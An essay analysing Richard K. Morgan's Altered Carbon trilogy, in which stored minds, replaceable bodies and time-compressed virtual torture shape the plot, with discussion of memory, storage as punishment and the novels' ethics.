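# Virtual torture and replaceable bodies in Altered Carbon

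## How stored minds and replaceable bodies work in the story

*Altered Carbon* (2002), a science-fiction novel by the English writer Richard K. Morgan, won the Philip K. Dick Award in 2003. It is a detective story set in the twenty-fifth century, in a society that records human minds and moves them from one body to another. Morgan wrote two sequels with the same narrator, *Broken Angels* (2003) and *Woken Furies* (2005), and Netflix adapted the books into a television series of eighteen episodes over two seasons (2018 and 2020). According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Morgan, Richard*, a costly form of potential immortality dominates the economy on the planets where the novels take place. The same technology lets captors run a stored mind in a simulation, torture it to death and start it again. When a body dies outside the simulation, the question is largely who will pay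 for a new one.

The narrator, Takeshi Kovacs, grew up on a colony planet called Harlan's World. He served as an Envoy, a soldier whom the ruling United Nations Protectorate trains to work in any body on any planet, and later turned to crime. In the prologue, commandos shoot him and his partner Sarah dead, and the state puts his mind into storage, without a body. He wakes in a stranger's body on Earth, 180 light-years from home, in Bay City (the former San Francisco). Laurens Bancroft has leased him from the prison authorities for up to six weeks to investigate Bancroft's own killing. Bancroft is a Meth (short for Methuselah), someone rich enough to live for centuries by changing bodies.

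Kristin Ortega, of the police division that handles injuries to bodies, has closed the case of Bancroft's death as a suicide, because the gun came from a safe that only he and his wife Miriam can open. Bancroft replies that suicide makes no sense, because he keeps a spare copy of his mind and knew he would wake up again. Ortega has a private reason to follow Kovacs around, since he is wearing the body of her lover, Elias Ryker, a disgraced police officer serving two hundred years in storage.

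Reileen Kawahara, a crime boss Kovacs knows from earlier in his life, is behind the case. Someone has murdered a Catholic prostitute at her airborne brothel. Catholics in the novel refuse to return in new bodies, even to testify, but a proposed UN measure, Resolution 653, would let the courts bring them back as witnesses. Kawahara asked Bancroft to help defeat the measure, and he refused. She and Miriam then had him drugged, and while drugged he killed another prostitute. He shot himself before his next backup so that the restored Bancroft would not know about the killing, which is why he could not remember his motive for suicide.

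### What the stack keeps and what the body keeps

Nearly everyone carries a stack, a small implant at the top of the spine, from early childhood. It continually records the person's memories and personality as digital data. In Penguin Random House's *Interview with Richard K. Morgan, author of Woken Furies*, Morgan says that after the person dies, others can run that data in a simulated environment, send it over a distance like a phone call, or put it into a new body. A body, whether natural, cloned or synthetic, is called a sleeve, and putting a stored mind into another one is called re-sleeving. The incoming mind overrides any personality the sleeve already has.

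The stack stores a person's mood along with their memories. In the first chapter of the novel *Altered Carbon*, Kovacs recalls that Envoy trainers teach recruits to let go before storage, because they will come out feeling whatever they felt going in. Kovacs had no time to do this. He comes out of the tank in Bay City thrashing, as if he had only just been shot, and searches his chest with one hand for the wounds that killed him on another planet. Terror therefore outlasts the body in which it was felt, and every later torture scene depends on this.

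Some cravings and desires stay with the body. Ryker smoked, and a few chapters in, Kovacs, who is wearing Ryker's sleeve, finds that his hands have taken out a cigarette without his deciding to. Late in the book he moves to a different sleeve and his desire for Ortega fades. He attributes the change to the loss of Ryker's "pheromonal interface", in a passage that SuperSummary's study guide *Altered Carbon* quotes. Trained reflexes and enhanced nerves also belong to the sleeve. Synthetic sleeves are cheap and feel cheap, and Kovacs complains that in one of them all food tastes like curried sawdust. The common summary of the mind as software and the body as a container therefore fits memory in these novels better than it fits appetite.

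### Who can pay

The same rules apply to everyone, but *A Political History of the Future* (Nussbaum, 2018) describes how access to new bodies depends on wealth. Most people from the middle class upward can afford insurance that covers one or two further lives. Richer people order custom-grown, genetically engineered sleeves, and the very rich keep vaults of their own clones and move from one to the next. Ordinary customers also have to grow old each time, which puts many off a third or fourth life, whereas Meths can change bodies before age becomes a nuisance.

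For people less well off than the insured, the technology is mainly an expense. Ortega struggles to pay the mortgage on Ryker's body to keep anyone else from taking it. Elizabeth Elliott, a murdered young woman, remains in storage because her father cannot afford a sleeve for her. In the opening of Random House's *Woken Furies*, a once-wealthy family learns to work for a living out of terror of "a single life span and no resleeve", but most of them are not very good at it and fall into debt and then petty crime. In Morgan's world, having only one life span, as every reader does, counts as ruin.

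### Backups, Real Death and the ban on two bodies

A stack protects its owner against the death of the body, but the owner needs a backup to survive the destruction of the stack itself. A backup is a copy of the mind at one moment, stored elsewhere. Bancroft's system makes one every 48 hours. According to Barnes & Noble's *Altered Carbon Holds Up as a Compelling Cyberpunk Mystery*, someone with a backup loses only "their freshest memories" if an attacker destroys their stack.

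Real Death is the loss of a person's stack and every backup. Most people have no backup, so a shot through the neck from an energy weapon is enough to cause it. A computer virus can also cause Real Death. At the battle of Innenin, years before the story opens, one drove Kovacs's friend Jimmy de Soto to mutilate himself and ruined his stack. Meths are harder to kill because they have backups. To kill Kawahara, an accomplice of Kovacs has to infect her remote backup with such a virus while Kovacs destroys the stack in her body with a grenade. If the stack survives, the law treats injuring or killing the body as a lesser offence called organic damage.

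An operator can start the same recorded mind twice, but the Protectorate forbids this and punishes it with erasure. SuperSummary's *Altered Carbon* describes an early case in which a man and a woman try to abduct Kovacs from his hotel. The hotel's guns kill both, and the police discover that both bodies held the same assassin, Dimitri Kadmin. He had arranged for an insurer to re-sleeve him after a supposed accident while his own people loaded a second copy into a black-market body.

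Asked why double-sleeving is a crime, Morgan told Penguin Random House that societies tend to criminalize what scares them, and that the practice "cuts at the fundamental roots of individual human identity". He added that the authorities do it themselves when it suits them, and compared the rule to a ban on amphetamines that exempts military pilots. A reader can also infer practical reasons for the ban, such as the trouble any court would have with two people who share one name and one bank account. But the ban is only a policy, so anyone willing to break the law, or powerful enough to ignore it, can have as many copies as there are bodies or machines to run them.

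### Virtual and time compression

A stored mind can have experiences without a body by running in virtual, a simulated environment where it feels as if it has one. Living people also visit virtual, for business or pleasure, through electrodes on the skin. Kovacs remembers the cramped booths of his youth and notes that as he earned more, "the ratio and resolution went up". Resolution is how convincing the simulation is. The ratio refers to time compression, which lets more time pass inside the simulation than outside.

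If the ratio were 100 to 1, to pick a number purely for illustration, five minutes outside would be more than eight hours inside. In an eight-hour shift, an interrogator could put a prisoner through about a month. Long imprisonment in an ordinary cell requires long guard duty, which time compression makes unnecessary.

### Three ways to start a mind again

The novels contain three operations that people discussing the story often treat as one and call "resetting" or "restoring" a victim. The operations differ in who is left with which memories.

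In a restart with memory, the operator restores the simulated body before each new session, but the victim remembers what happened to the last one and knows what is coming. The clinic that interrogates Kovacs in the first novel works this way. Ordinary re-sleeving from an intact stack has much the same structure in the physical world, as Kovacs's first minutes in Bay City show.

A mind restarted from backup returns to an earlier state and remembers nothing since. Bancroft, for example, wakes in a fresh clone with almost two days missing. He killed someone and then died during that time, and he is sincerely puzzled by both the gap and the police. Whatever he went through in those hours still happened, though nobody is left who can recall it.

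Parallel copies are several running minds made from one recording. Near the end of the first novel, Kovacs copies himself, a crime he had seen Kadmin commit. One Kovacs stays in Ryker's body and goes away with Miriam Bancroft to draw off surveillance, while the other attacks Kawahara's airship. The law permits only one of them, and the Kovacs who went with Miriam does not survive the book. The survivor never learns directly what happened between the other copy and Miriam, and has to guess from the offhand way she pours herself a drink without offering him one. In *Woken Furies*, Kovacs's enemies send a younger copy of him to kill him.

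A restart from backup and a parallel copy use the same recording and equipment, but they differ in whether the earlier mind is still running when the new one starts. If a technician had woken Bancroft's clone an hour before the shot, there would have been two Bancrofts.

Suppose a captor kills a prisoner a hundred times. If the prisoner keeps their memories each time, one person remembers a hundred deaths. If the captor restores the prisoner each time from a backup made before the first death, there are still a hundred deaths, but the person who wakes afterwards remembers none of them. If the captor runs a hundred copies in parallel and kills each one, a hundred people have each died once. It is hard to say whether these cases are equally bad, and using the word "reset" obscures that question.

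### What a story can be evidence for

In the interview that accompanies Penguin Random House's *Broken Angels*, Morgan says that he develops a plot by imagining a technology and then asking who controls it, who benefits, who suffers and why. He answers by looking at what current technology does to people, and he assumes that human nature will barely change in five hundred years. The resulting story explores what the technology would make possible for people much like us, and what motives it would give them.

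Fiction can be useful here because readers can work out what follows from its rules. Morgan's rule that minds are backed up every 48 hours gives a guilty man a reason to shoot himself that no guilty man has today. Readers can check that this follows without trusting Morgan about anything else. They can also take the rules further than he did. Nussbaum suggests that poor but beautiful people in such a world would sell their bodies outright and live on the proceeds in cheaper ones, which she thinks the novel only hints at.

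Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) starts from similar premises and also arrives at inequality among stored minds. Lampadius, in *Immortality and Digital Rebirth in Science Fiction*, points out that Egan's uploaded people must buy their processing power, so the poorer ones run more slowly. Egan and Morgan write in related parts of one genre and are hardly independent, but their agreement suggests that this inequality comes from the premise that running stored minds costs money, and owes little to the needs of Morgan's murder plot.

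A story can also test a concept, such as survival by copying, by putting it in situations where it might fail. If the man who wakes in the clone is Bancroft, then by the same reasoning both of Kadmin's bodies held Kadmin, yet from the first minute they were two people who could not feel each other's pain. Such duplication is illegal in the novel, but the ban doesn't resolve the puzzle. Lampadius cites the caution that a copy is a duplicate and not necessarily a continuation of the person. The narration makes that easy to forget, because Kovacs says "I" before he dies and "I" when he wakes, and when he splits in two, Morgan follows only one of him. A first-person narrator will seem to survive almost anything, so the reader's sense that Kovacs has survived is weak evidence that anyone would.

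The novels provide no evidence about whether stacks could exist, because Morgan stipulates the device and never has to build it. He told Penguin Random House that he assumed humans had invented it, whereas the series gives it an alien origin. The story's rules work equally well either way, so they depend little on any explanation of the engineering.

The plot also can't show that people would abuse such a device, or how often. Morgan says in the same interview that a novelist's only obligation is to tell a good story. A torturer is more useful in a violent thriller than the thousands of uneventful re-sleevings that presumably take place in Bay City every week, so the number of atrocities in the book reflects its genre. Estimating how likely they are would require other evidence, such as the record of how people have treated their captives.

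## The virtual interrogation in the novel

About a third of the way through *Altered Carbon*, Kovacs himself becomes a prisoner in virtual. His captors work at the Wei Clinic, a medical business that trades in stolen bodies. They torture him for information, but what makes the torture worse does not always help them get it.

### From the capture to the revenge

Kovacs gets into trouble by lying about who he is. While investigating Bancroft's death, he visits the brothel where Elizabeth Elliott worked and meets Louise, also known as Anemone, who knew her. In *Lihan ikeestä manipulaatiomatriisiin*, a Finnish master's thesis on the novel, Uusi-Seppälä (2020) writes that Kovacs tells Louise he is Elizabeth's mother, Irene. Re-sleeving makes the story believable even from a man in his forties, and Louise agrees to help. She is tortured to death for it. Kovacs ends up at the clinic, where the interrogators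 want to know why he is investigating the Bancroft case.

Kovacs's captors are unsure whom they have caught. Louise thought he was Irene, his face is Ryker's, and the mind in the stack is his own. According to Books That Slay's plot summary, *Altered Carbon Summary, Characters and Themes*, the captors mistake him for Ryker. This would be a natural mistake, since his face is all they can see of him.

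They do not let him keep that face in the simulation. People normally enter virtual in the body they are living in. Kovacs explains that we attach quickly to whatever sleeve we have, and that "that form blanks out previous incarnations". When he visits a police simulation later in the book, he still looks like Ryker and still enjoys Ryker's cigarettes. At the clinic, according to Refinery29 (2018), he finds himself in a woman's body, a choice that the makers of the series dropped. The interrogators injure this body severely, and some of the violence is sexual. The prisoner can tell at once from the change of body that his captors control his physical form.

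Accounts differ on whether the victim dies before each restart. According to TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, virtual torture takes the victim "to within an inch of their life", and then the simulated body resets while the memories stay. In Books That Slay's summary, the captors repeatedly kill Kovacs and revive him. The wiki entry covers what the technology allows in general and the summary condenses the plot, so neither is good evidence for exactly where the clinic stops. I don't think the difference matters much, because the victim suffers much the same whether the operator restores the body just before death or just after.

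The evidence about memory is better. Kovacs leaves the simulation knowing what the clinic did to him and goes back to take revenge, so the operators cannot have returned his mind to its state before the first session. They might still have erased his memory of a session, but nothing in the plot requires it, and in the fan account his memories carry over from each reset to the next.

Kovacs gets out by telling the interrogators that he is an Envoy. This is partly a bluff, because he has the training but no longer belongs to the Corps, and nobody there is looking for him. The captors let him go. Trepp, a contract killer in a synthetic sleeve, offers to take him to "Ray", the person behind the clinic's operation, who turns out to be Reileen Kawahara. Kovacs burns the body Trepp is wearing and gets away.

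Kovacs attacks the brothel first. Its owner, Jerry Sedaka, admits to passing his workers' bodies on to the clinic for spare parts and pleads that "it's just business". At the clinic, Kovacs finds surgeons and machines cutting up Louise's body. "I killed every person I met, and melted their stacks to slag," he reports. Uusi-Seppälä points out that he does this whether or not his victims had any part in Louise's death or his own torture. The clinic's torture had left Kovacs able to walk out, but melting the staff's stacks means Real Death for anyone without a backup.

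Before the attack, Kovacs has been thinking of a text by Quellcrist Falconer, a revolutionary from his home planet. She warns that powerful people will torture and kill the powerless and then insult them by calling it business, and she advises her readers to "make it personal". Kawahara later tells Kovacs, as Falconer predicted, that the clinic's staff "had no personal interest in you at all". She is probably right. The staff want an answer from Kovacs and do not need to hate him to torture him. Ortega dislikes the clinic but is still appalled by the killings.

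### What the simulation takes away

A torturer working on a living body has to keep the victim alive, and the victim may die anyway. Death is a disaster for the victim, but it ends both the pain and the interrogation. Louise's killers can do nothing more to her and learn nothing more from her once she dies, because her religion forbids her to return in a new body. Kovacs cannot escape the simulation by dying, because the operator supplies another simulated body if his fails.

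According to an unsigned text in Chapter 26, people dreamed for millennia of a heaven and a hell "uncurtailed by the structures of life and death", and virtual reality now lets anyone with a large enough power generator create both. Fantasy Literature's *Woken Furies by Richard K. Morgan*, a review of the third novel, makes the same point about the stack, whose owner may wake in a paradise or a torture chamber depending on who got hold of the stack.

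Simulation also makes unconsciousness optional. A person in enough pain may faint, and someone who has lost enough blood will. A simulated body has only the responses its programmers give it, so an operator can leave out fainting, or restore the body and continue the interrogation. Morgan does not dwell on this, but it follows from his premises as directly as the restarts do.

The simulation also leaves no wounds. Kovacs's burns and broken skin exist only in a virtual body that disappears when the program ends, so a doctor who examined Ryker's sleeve afterwards would find no trace of them. Scars are often the best evidence that a survivor of ordinary torture has, but Kovacs has only his word, and he is a convicted criminal on lease. The clinic may also benefit commercially, because it sells stolen bodies and virtual interrogation does not damage them.

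### An hour and a night at full speed

Ordinary interrogators are usually short of time, because someone may come looking for the prisoner or the information may become outdated. Time compression removes most of this pressure if the ratio of virtual to real time is high enough.

TV Tropes gives the only definite figure in circulation, that one day outside can be eight or nine months in virtual. At an average of about 30.4 days a month, the prisoner can experience between 244 and 274 days for each day outside.

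| Time outside | Inside, at eight months a day | Inside, at nine months a day |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 4 hours 4 minutes | 4 hours 34 minutes |
| One hour | 10.1 days | 11.4 days |
| One night (eight hours) | 2.7 months | 3 months |
| 48 hours | 16 months | 18 months |
| Six weeks | 28 years | 31.5 years |

If each session lasted two virtual hours and the next began at once, the captors could fit more than 120 sessions into a real hour and about a thousand into a night. At this speed, Kovacs's six-week lease would last about as long as Irene Elliott's thirty-year sentence, but Irene is in storage and experiences none of hers.

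The figure comes from a fan and describes virtual at full speed, and the Wei Clinic may have run its machine more slowly. Even at ten to one, though, a night outside would mean more than three days of torture inside without rest.

High speeds also make it hard for interrogators to talk to the prisoner. A question that takes five seconds to ask from outside would last at least twenty minutes for a prisoner running at the full ratio. To hold a conversation, the questioner has to enter the simulation and live at the same speed, so a night's work would last nearly three months for the questioner too. Otherwise the captors must slow the program down whenever they want to talk, or leave the questions to software. The fan account raises the possibility of someone setting the machine to full speed "and just... forgetting about it". This would work as punishment but would be a poor way to get information.

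Time compression lets the captors get many more statements from the prisoner, but they cannot check them any faster. If the prisoner gives a name, someone outside the simulation still has to look for that person in real time, though the captors can pause the program while they wait.

### What the prisoner keeps

The clinic's staff can run Kovacs's mind on a machine, so it is odd that they have to question him. His memories are data, and outsiders in this world can sometimes read such data. According to SuperSummary, Irene Elliott was a "dipper", a hacker who broke into the channels between Earth and its satellites and pieced together moments from the lives of people in transit. The staff evidently cannot read Kovacs's memories this way, or cannot do so well enough to find the one fact they need.

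The scene depends on that limit, because captors who could simply look up an answer would not need torture to get information. They might still want it to punish someone or to put pressure on a third person. Kawahara later threatens to have Sarah tortured to make Kovacs obey.

The simulation gives Kovacs's captors complete control over his body and surroundings, but they still have to ask him for information, and he can choose to lie. Pain can make him want to speak, but it doesn't ensure that his answers are true.

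Memory helps both the prisoner and his interrogators. A prisoner who remembers the last session dreads the next, and the interrogators can use that dread before they touch him. But he also remembers what they asked, what they seemed to know already and which answers made them hesitate. If they restarted him from a backup each time, he would lose all of that. They could then try one approach after another on a man who had never heard the questions, and compare his answers. He would be less frightened at the start of each session, but probably much worse at lying.

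Kovacs's lie is well chosen because his captors do not have to believe it fully. Suppose they think there is a one-in-ten chance that he is a serving Envoy. If they continue, they may learn why one man is asking about Bancroft, but they also run a one-in-ten risk of retaliation from the most feared soldiers in the Protectorate. Letting him go is prudent even if they think he is probably bluffing. More torture would not easily settle the question, since a real Envoy and a good liar would both keep telling the same story.

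The interrogation ends with the captors deceived. They had a prisoner who could not die and as much time as they wanted, yet they let him go because of a false claim. His escape is consistent with the story's rules, which let an interrogator inflict unlimited pain but provide no new way to recognize an honest answer. However, Morgan needed his narrator to escape, and the novel cannot show whether torture gets at the truth in real life.

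### What Envoy training can and cannot do

The Envoys exist because the Protectorate can send a mind between planets much faster than a body. As Kovacs says in chapter 3, "it's the pure mind that gets freighted", without the sleeve's enhancements. The Corps therefore based its training on mental disciplines that, in Kovacs's account, Asian cultures had practised for thousands of years. At the clinic, Kovacs is in a simulated body that someone else designed, so he can't use the reflexes built into Ryker's sleeve, but he still has his training.

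The first lesson is to let go before storage: "Stick it in neutral and float." Kovacs believes the alternative is psychosis. His trainer, Virginia Vidaura, demonstrates the lesson on her way to serve eighty to a hundred years in storage. She tells him not to worry, lights a cigarette because she no longer cares about her lungs, and sets off down the corridor "as if to a tedious briefing".

A restart in virtual resembles a transfer to a new sleeve, so the lesson about letting go should apply there too. An untrained prisoner would carry the terror of one session into the next undamaged body, while someone who could let go in time might begin each session calmer. But letting go requires a moment's warning, which the commandos didn't give Kovacs. An interrogator chooses when each session ends and has no reason to give any warning.

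The training is probably more useful to Kovacs as a way of thinking. He describes Envoy intuition as a heightened awareness of pattern, which lets him guess the whole from a few traces and fill in the details later. A prisoner with this skill is well placed to work out what his captors fear. Kovacs can then use the Corps's reputation against them, which an equally brave but untrained prisoner could not have done as convincingly.

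None of this makes him immune. According to TV Tropes, it takes extensive training and an iron will to withstand virtual torture "even in small doses", and enough of it will all but destroy anyone's mind. The novel also suggests that an Envoy's self-control has limits. After Kovacs arrives on Earth, he keeps seeing images of Sarah's death. One evening, while dressing in front of a mirror, he becomes convinced that somebody else is wearing his sleeve, and for some moments he is afraid to think in case the man in the mirror notices him. This happens even though he knows the name for the condition and knows that experienced people get it too.

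Uusi-Seppälä argues that the novel's society expects Envoys to discard their own history whenever they change bodies, and that Kovacs never manages to. His return to the clinic fits that reading. He has his freedom and a whole, unmarked body, and according to his training he should put the episode behind him, but he goes back and kills the staff. Yet the Corps also trained him to kill, and he says elsewhere that what Envoys learn is so close to crime that "there's almost no difference". The massacre may therefore show either that his training has failed or that he is doing what it prepared him to do.

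## Other uses of stored minds and cheap death in the novels

The Wei Clinic is a criminal business, but people in Morgan's novels also lose control of their minds and bodies for more ordinary reasons. Courts store the minds of prisoners, families leave relatives in storage because they can't afford a body, and enemies hold stored minds hostage. Whoever holds the recording of a person's mind decides whether that person wakes up, in which body and for what purpose.

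### A killing with a price and a witness

Because organic damage leaves the stack intact, a murder victim can come back to testify against the killer, as Nussbaum explains, and then sue for the cost of a new sleeve. The money can't undo the experience of dying, which the victim presumably wakes up still feeling, as Kovacs did.

Organic damage is still a serious crime. It is one of the two offences for which Virginia Vidaura, Kovacs's old trainer, is sentenced to eighty to a hundred years. Some crimes carry two hundred years, the sentence Ryker received. According to TV Tropes, people call this the "double barrel". How harsh these sentences are depends on what prisoners go through while serving them.

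### Prison storage and the sale of the body

When a court sends someone to storage, the person's body becomes state property, according to Nussbaum, and joins the pool from which released convicts get their sleeves. Some bodies go to paying customers instead. Irene Elliott went into storage for hacking, and years later, according to SuperSummary, her husband Victor saw a corporate woman on television wearing her body. Criminals get bodies elsewhere. In a passage SuperSummary quotes, a black-market agent buys "some catatonia case from a local hospital", wipes the patient's mind and loads a client's in its place.

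Morgan told Penguin Random House that prisoners "get filed away on a shelf" and wake up in whatever body the authorities have available. In the novel's first chapter, the warden who signs Kovacs out says he never saw the case for "wasting good flesh and blood" on people like Kovacs.

Released prisoners return with their minds unchanged, but in strangers' bodies and to people who have gone on living without them. Nussbaum mentions that Kovacs sees a young black family struggling to accept a father who has come back as a middle-aged white man. Another parolee says that when she slept with her husband in her new body, it felt as if he were cheating on her.

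### Is storage blank?

Accounts of the novels disagree about whether prisoners are conscious during their sentences. TV Tropes calls storage a "mind prison" and says that virtual prisons let people serve more than a normal lifespan, but the same page also says that Envoys go to "sleep" and wake up decades or centuries later.

The first chapter shows that people in storage are unconscious. Kovacs's rule that people come out of storage feeling whatever they felt going in could not be true of someone who had been conscious for eighty years, because nobody stays in one mood that long. His own panic on waking suggests that no time has passed for him since the commandos shot him. He remembers nothing of the journey and has to work out from the guard's accent and the stronger gravity that he is on another planet. The Envoy lesson about letting go also covers only the moment before storage, but prisoners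 who were awake inside would need advice about the following decades too.

Virtual is separate from storage, and an operator has to start it. Kovacs and Ortega, for example, have to arrange a virtual interrogation to question the captured Kadmin. Ordinary storage is therefore blank unless the people holding the stack run the prisoner in a simulation, which they could do at any time during the sentence without the prisoner being able to prevent it.

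If stored minds experience nothing, storage may not be a punishment. A viewer of the television series, which raises the same doubt, compared fifty years in storage to "an afternoon nap". Road Block, in *[Altered Carbon] Robocop in Blade Runner on LSD*, a forum thread, replied that skipping someone forward fifty years would destroy their social, family and business ties.

Storage seems to punish by deprivation, which makes it closer to exile than to a prison cell. Irene Elliott does not suffer during her thirty-year sentence, but her husband grows older without her and someone murders her daughter. She will learn all of this at once when she wakes up. Most of the suffering her sentence causes falls on her family while she is stored, and she suffers only after it ends.

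The severity of the punishment therefore depends on what the convict has to lose outside. A parent of small children loses much more than a person with no ties. According to TV Tropes, Envoys hardly mind storage because the Corps keeps them in it between deployments, and erasure is the only sentence that deters them. Lengthening a sentence from one century to two may make little difference to a prisoner whose friends all die during the first.

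The state has little reason to keep sentences short. A stack on a shelf needs no food and hardly any guarding, and the state gains a usable body on the day of each conviction. Another viewer in the same thread suspected that the courts in the series exist mainly to supply the market in sleeves, though the novels don't establish that motive.

### Elizabeth Elliott

Elizabeth Elliott ended up in storage without committing a crime punishable by it. When she found out that a stranger was using her mother's body, she became a prostitute in Bay City to earn enough to buy it back. Someone killed her there, but her stack survived. According to SuperSummary, the trial uncovered nothing, and Elizabeth went into storage to wait until her father could pay for a sleeve.

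Elizabeth, like her mother Irene, is stored with her mind intact but inactive. The state has to find Irene some sort of body when her sentence ends, as it would for a convicted murderer, but a murder victim from a poor family, like Elizabeth, has no fixed limit on her wait. She has the right to sue for a new sleeve, but it is of no use to her unless a court identifies a killer who can pay.

Elizabeth does not suffer from the delay, because she experiences nothing in storage. But she loses the life she would otherwise be living, and the people in it get older each year. Her father is free, but he does suffer from the delay, because he spends his days knowing that his daughter could be alive if he had more money.

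### The brothel killings and Resolution 653

Nussbaum writes that one of the Meths' pleasures is killing young prostitutes, whom the organizers reassure by promising to re-sleeve them in a body of their choice. The promise is false. If the organizers kept it, the woman would be selling the client her death. She would still have to go through it, but she would come back in a body she might like better.

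In a speech that TV Tropes reproduces, Kawahara tells Kovacs that machines cost money to build, whereas people reproduce by themselves. Recruiting a real woman and using her up costs less than setting up a virtual version of the same entertainment: "Real human flesh is cheaper than a machine." It is also cheaper and safer for Kawahara to leave the victim dead, because buying her a new sleeve would add the price of a body to every killing and bring back a witness.

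To do that safely, Kawahara uses the Catholic objection to re-sleeving. Murder victims in this world can normally testify. A killer can try to prevent this by destroying the stack, but that is Real Death, a graver crime, and a victim rich enough to have a backup may testify anyway. A Catholic's stack carries a note of the owner's religion. According to TV Tropes, nobody may revive a person with such a note, or even question them in virtual reality. The killer can therefore keep a Catholic victim from testifying without destroying the stack.

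Criminals also exploit this rule by recruiting Catholics for jobs in which they may have to die, such as prostitution and running drugs. Some criminals and corrupt police officers forge the note and plant it in the stacks of people who never held the belief. Forgery may explain why accounts of Kawahara's brothel seem to conflict. Nussbaum mentions the promise of a new body, but SuperSummary reports that Kawahara hires only Catholics, to whom such a promise should mean nothing. The promise would make sense if some of the women had been falsely marked as Catholic.

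On the day Kovacs arrives, Catholics are demonstrating against Resolution 653, which would let courts wake dead Catholics as witnesses. Many of them believe that re-sleeving kills the soul, a view Nussbaum finds hard to reconcile with Catholic theology. If that belief is true, a court that woke a murdered woman would harm her more than her killer did. Even if it is false, the court would be running her mind for its own purposes, against her stated wishes. The resolution concerns testimony, so it would not by itself entitle her to a body afterwards.

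The main argument for the resolution is that it would protect people who are still alive. Kawahara's business depends on knowing that the victims will never speak, and it would become risky to run once courts could wake them, even if they seldom did. A compromise that respected genuine refusals and ignored forged ones would be hard to apply, because the dead woman is the best witness to whether her note is genuine, and nobody may wake her to ask. The resolution passes at the end of the novel, which removes the killers' protection but also the right of sincere believers to stay dead.

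### The threat to Sarah

Sarah, the partner who died beside Kovacs in the prologue, is in storage when Kawahara uses her to threaten him. Kawahara wants Kovacs to persuade Bancroft that he killed himself and to stop looking for the reason. According to SuperSummary, if Kovacs refuses, Kawahara will load Sarah's mind into virtual and test new methods of torture on her.

This threat is further evidence that stored minds experience nothing. Kawahara can frighten Kovacs with what would happen to Sarah if her mind were started because nothing is happening to her now. Being restored would rescue Elizabeth Elliott, but Sarah's harm would begin when she woke, with her mind still in the middle of the gunfight that killed her.

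A stored mind makes a convenient hostage. Sarah doesn't need feeding, can't escape and won't die of neglect, so Kawahara can keep the threat going for as long as she likes. Kovacs can't check whether she has already carried it out. He could not fully trust a release either, because operators can copy recordings. Kawahara could hand over Sarah's stack and keep a copy to threaten him with later, whereas an ordinary kidnapper loses that leverage when the hostage is returned.

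Kovacs appears to obey at first. With the help of Irene Elliott, whom Kawahara has released at his request, he fakes evidence that Bancroft caught a virus in a virtual brothel and shot himself to protect his backups. Bancroft believes it. Kovacs then goes after Kawahara, and her Real Death ends the threat.

### Bancroft's two days, Trepp's murder and the second Kovacs

Bancroft uses restoration to erase his memory of killing a prostitute. He kills himself and destroys his stack before the next backup. If he had only shot himself through the heart, technicians would have taken the stack out of his spine and restored him with the memory. The Bancroft restored from the earlier backup wakes up in a new clone without the memory, the guilt or any idea why he died.

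Bancroft chose to erase his own memory, which makes him unusual among the people in this section. But he felt guilty until he died, and only the man who woke up afterwards was free of the guilt. The woman was still dead, and Kawahara and Miriam still knew what had happened. The erasure was also so thorough that Bancroft could not believe he had killed himself, and he hired a detective to find out what he had arranged to forget.

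The method works only if there is enough time between backups. According to TV Tropes, remote backups take place every second by the time of *Woken Furies*, so a guilty man would have no time to act between them. In the first novel, the method also requires enough money for a backup. Victor Elliott could not have used it to forget a killing, because without a backup the same shot would have killed him permanently.

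Kovacs kills the mercenary Trepp as he escapes from the clinic's people. When they next meet, she has a new body, does not remember the killing and holds no grudge. They later spend most of a day drinking and taking drugs together, and she saves his life twice. Kovacs, by contrast, remembered the clinic and took revenge on it. Two characters in a thriller are weak evidence, and Trepp is a professional who might have forgiven Kovacs anyway. Still, a captor who wanted to avoid revenge would have good reason to restore his victims from a backup made before he harmed them.

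After Kawahara's death, the authorities erase the second Kovacs, the copy who went away with Miriam Bancroft, without restoring him. Before that, he makes the other Kovacs promise to conceal Miriam's part in the affair. He would hardly need a promise if both copies were certain to want the same thing, so even this brief separation seems to have given him concerns of his own.

The erased Kovacs and the dead Bancroft are each survived by a nearly identical man who is missing a short stretch of memory. But the two Kovacses could talk to each other, and one of them knew that the other would outlive him. In *Woken Furies*, the same law makes enemies of Kovacs and his younger copy. The ruling Harlan family has started up a recording of him from about two hundred years earlier, and since only one of them may legally exist, each has a reason to want the other dead.

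### An execution machine in *Broken Angels*

In *Broken Angels*, Kovacs fights for a mercenary force called Carrera's Wedge, then deserts to join a salvage expedition. When the Wedge catches up with the expedition, it sentences one member, Sutjiadi, to a public death by torture for killing a Wedge officer. The Wedge uses the anatomiser, a converted piece of medical equipment. According to TV Tropes, it takes the victim's body apart layer by layer over several days, scanning him constantly to cause the most pain with the least risk of death. If he is about to faint, it injects stimulants and eases off just enough to keep him awake.

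The anatomiser postpones death and prevents unconsciousness in a living body, and these are two of the things that make virtual torture so bad. A society with very good medicine and no way of recording minds could build the same machine, so not all of the cruelty in these books follows from Morgan's central invention.

Torture of a stored mind in a simulation can be repeated and run faster than real time. The anatomiser uses up a body and then has to stop, and the executioners must wait through the same days as the victim. The Wedge probably chose this slower and more expensive method so that the assembled soldiers could watch. A simulation would hurt Sutjiadi just as much, but they would see only a man lying still, or a stack plugged into a machine. During the execution, Kovacs frees his companions and kills the Wedge unit.

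### The priests in *Woken Furies*

Kovacs's worst act comes in *Woken Furies*. After leaving storage, Sarah had a daughter and later tried to re-sleeve her, which the New Revelation, a religious movement on Harlan's World, forbids. The sect executed Sarah and threw both of their stacks into the sea, where nobody can find them. Kovacs hunts down and kills the priests he holds responsible, then has some of their stacks put into animals that fight for sport. TV Tropes reports that other animals repeatedly tear them limb from limb, and that the priests quickly become feral and insane.

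This torture has the same structure as the one the Wei Clinic inflicted on Kovacs, in which the victim is restarted with his memories intact. The priests must remember their earlier deaths, since a mind that began afresh each time would have no reason to deteriorate. But the clinic wanted an answer, and Kovacs escaped by giving one. The priests have nothing that Kovacs wants, so nothing they could say would make it stop. Each new animal must also be a desecration to them, because they believe re-sleeving is forbidden.

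If their stacks are undamaged, Sarah and her daughter probably feel nothing, like any prisoner in storage. At the end of the book, Kovacs hopes alien technology may one day locate them. The sect took away everything they had, perhaps for ever, but it is not hurting them now. If suffering is the measure, Kovacs has done worse to the priests than they did to Sarah.

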